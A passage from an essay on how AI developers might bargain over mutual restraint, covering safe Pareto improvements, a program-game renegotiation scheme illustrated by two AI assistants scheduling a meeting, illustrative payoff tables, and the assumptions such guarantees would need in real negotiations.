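Developers could also agree in advance on what happens if their offers are incompatible. Such an agreement could be a "safe Pareto improvement", a change to how parties bargain that never leaves any of them worse off and sometimes leaves at least one better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. Macé and colleagues give the example of two parties about to fight over territory. If they know how likely each is to win, they can hold a lottery with the same odds and avoid the losses of a war.

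*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies parties that bargain through computer programs able to read each other's code. In one example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their users. The first slot is worth 3 to user 1 and 1 to user 2, the second is worth 1 to user 1 and 3 to user 2, and the third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its own user's favourite slot, the users don't meet and both get nothing.

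The assistants can avoid this by adding a renegotiation step to their programs:

1. Each program works out what would happen if both stuck to their original demands.
2. If that would waste possible gains, each program names an outcome that is at least as good for both.
3. If they name the same outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise they keep to their original demands.

Here, both could name the third slot. But the parties may also have to bargain over which improvement to choose. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program specify a *set* of acceptable outcomes, and this set can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a fixed rule picks an outcome from the overlap that can't be improved for one party without hurting the other.

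Each party can then provably get at least what it would get in its least favourite efficient outcome. In the meeting example, this guarantees each user a payoff of 1. The guarantee doesn't require the parties to share beliefs or predict each other correctly. It can't be higher in general, because under some beliefs that meet the theorem's assumptions, the parties have no reason to accept more than this minimum.

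In the restraint example, a developer's least favourite efficient outcome is to bear all 100 units itself. The guarantee is useful only if the developer prefers even this outcome to having no deal:

| Value of agreement to each | Payoff without a deal | Payoff from bearing all 100 units | Improvement from the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | −40 | 0 | 40 |

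In the last two rows, if the developers' original offers are incompatible, they could provide the guarantee by each bearing 100 units of restraint. Together they would bear twice as much as necessary, but each would still be better off than without a deal.

### What would companies need for the guarantee to work?

The theorem relies on several assumptions:

- The parties make their commitments independently and at the same time.
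- Each party can verify and rely on the other's commitments.
- Each knows what every outcome is worth to the other and which strategies the other could use.
- Neither thinks that adding the renegotiation option will make the other bargain harder.
- A party includes the option when doing so makes no difference to its expected payoff.

The fourth assumption is plausible in the theorem because A adds only outcomes that give B no more than it would get from its least favourite efficient outcome or would have received anyway, whichever is higher. B therefore has no reason to bargain harder for them. If A also added outcomes that were better for B, B might refuse deals that favoured A.

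Companies would find these conditions hard to meet. A developer can't read a rival's decision procedure as if it were a program, and a rival's board could change its mind. Developers also respond to each other's announcements instead of committing at the same time, and they don't know exactly how much their rivals value an agreement. Macé and colleagues think the result would extend easily to private information if the parties could commit to disclosing it under certain conditions. But a company would first need to make its disclosures legal and verifiable.

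DiGiovanni and colleagues call their setting idealised but suggest that countries could approximate it by passing climate laws that take effect only if other countries pass certain laws. AI developers might similarly use contracts, if regulators allowed it.

Even a working guarantee could make some developers bargain harder. The theorem compares each strategy with the same strategy plus renegotiation, but a developer with a guarantee may choose a different strategy. Suppose an agreement is worth 150 to each developer and both are guaranteed at least 50:

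| What each expects of the other | Offer without guarantee | Payoff | Offer with guarantee | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A soft bargainer (h = 1/2) | 50 | 100 | 33 | 50 |
| Any offer equally likely (h = 1) | 75 | 75 | 50 | 100 |
| A hard bargainer (h = 2) | 100 | 50 | 67 | 83 |

The guarantee makes failure to reach a deal less harmful, so every developer offers less. This helps developers who would have offered too much. But the pair in the first row, who would have reached an efficient deal without the guarantee, now offer too little to reach one and have to rely on the guaranteed payoff.

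### Which conclusions hold in real negotiations?

The exact offers in these examples depend on invented payoffs and simple beliefs, so developers shouldn't use them as targets. A more general result is that a developer should be willing to give up less for an agreement it thinks its rival may break, whether the parties bargain once or many times.

Developers negotiating a single standard for everyone can also fail to agree if they expect each other to bargain softly. If each thinks the other will give way on the length of a delay, both may hold out. But if their limits are compatible, they can choose one delay between those limits, so generous offers from both don't result in too much restraint.

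Misjudging a fallback is less serious if the developers can keep talking. In the earlier example, B offered A 50, well above A's fallback of 20. The deal failed only because neither could respond to the other's offer. If they could, A might raise its offer from 40 to 50, or B might raise its offer from 50 to 60. Further talks wouldn't help if B refused to offer more than 20, because A would do at least as well without a deal.

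The chance to try again can also change which mistake is worse. When B underestimated A's fallback, the developers lost a deal worth 80 more to them in total than no deal, whereas they bore only 10 unnecessary units when B overestimated it. If a failed round only delays the deal and reduces its gains by 5%, they lose 4 instead of 80, so risking failure may be better than offering too much. If the delay halves the gains, they lose 40, and offering too much is again the smaller mistake.
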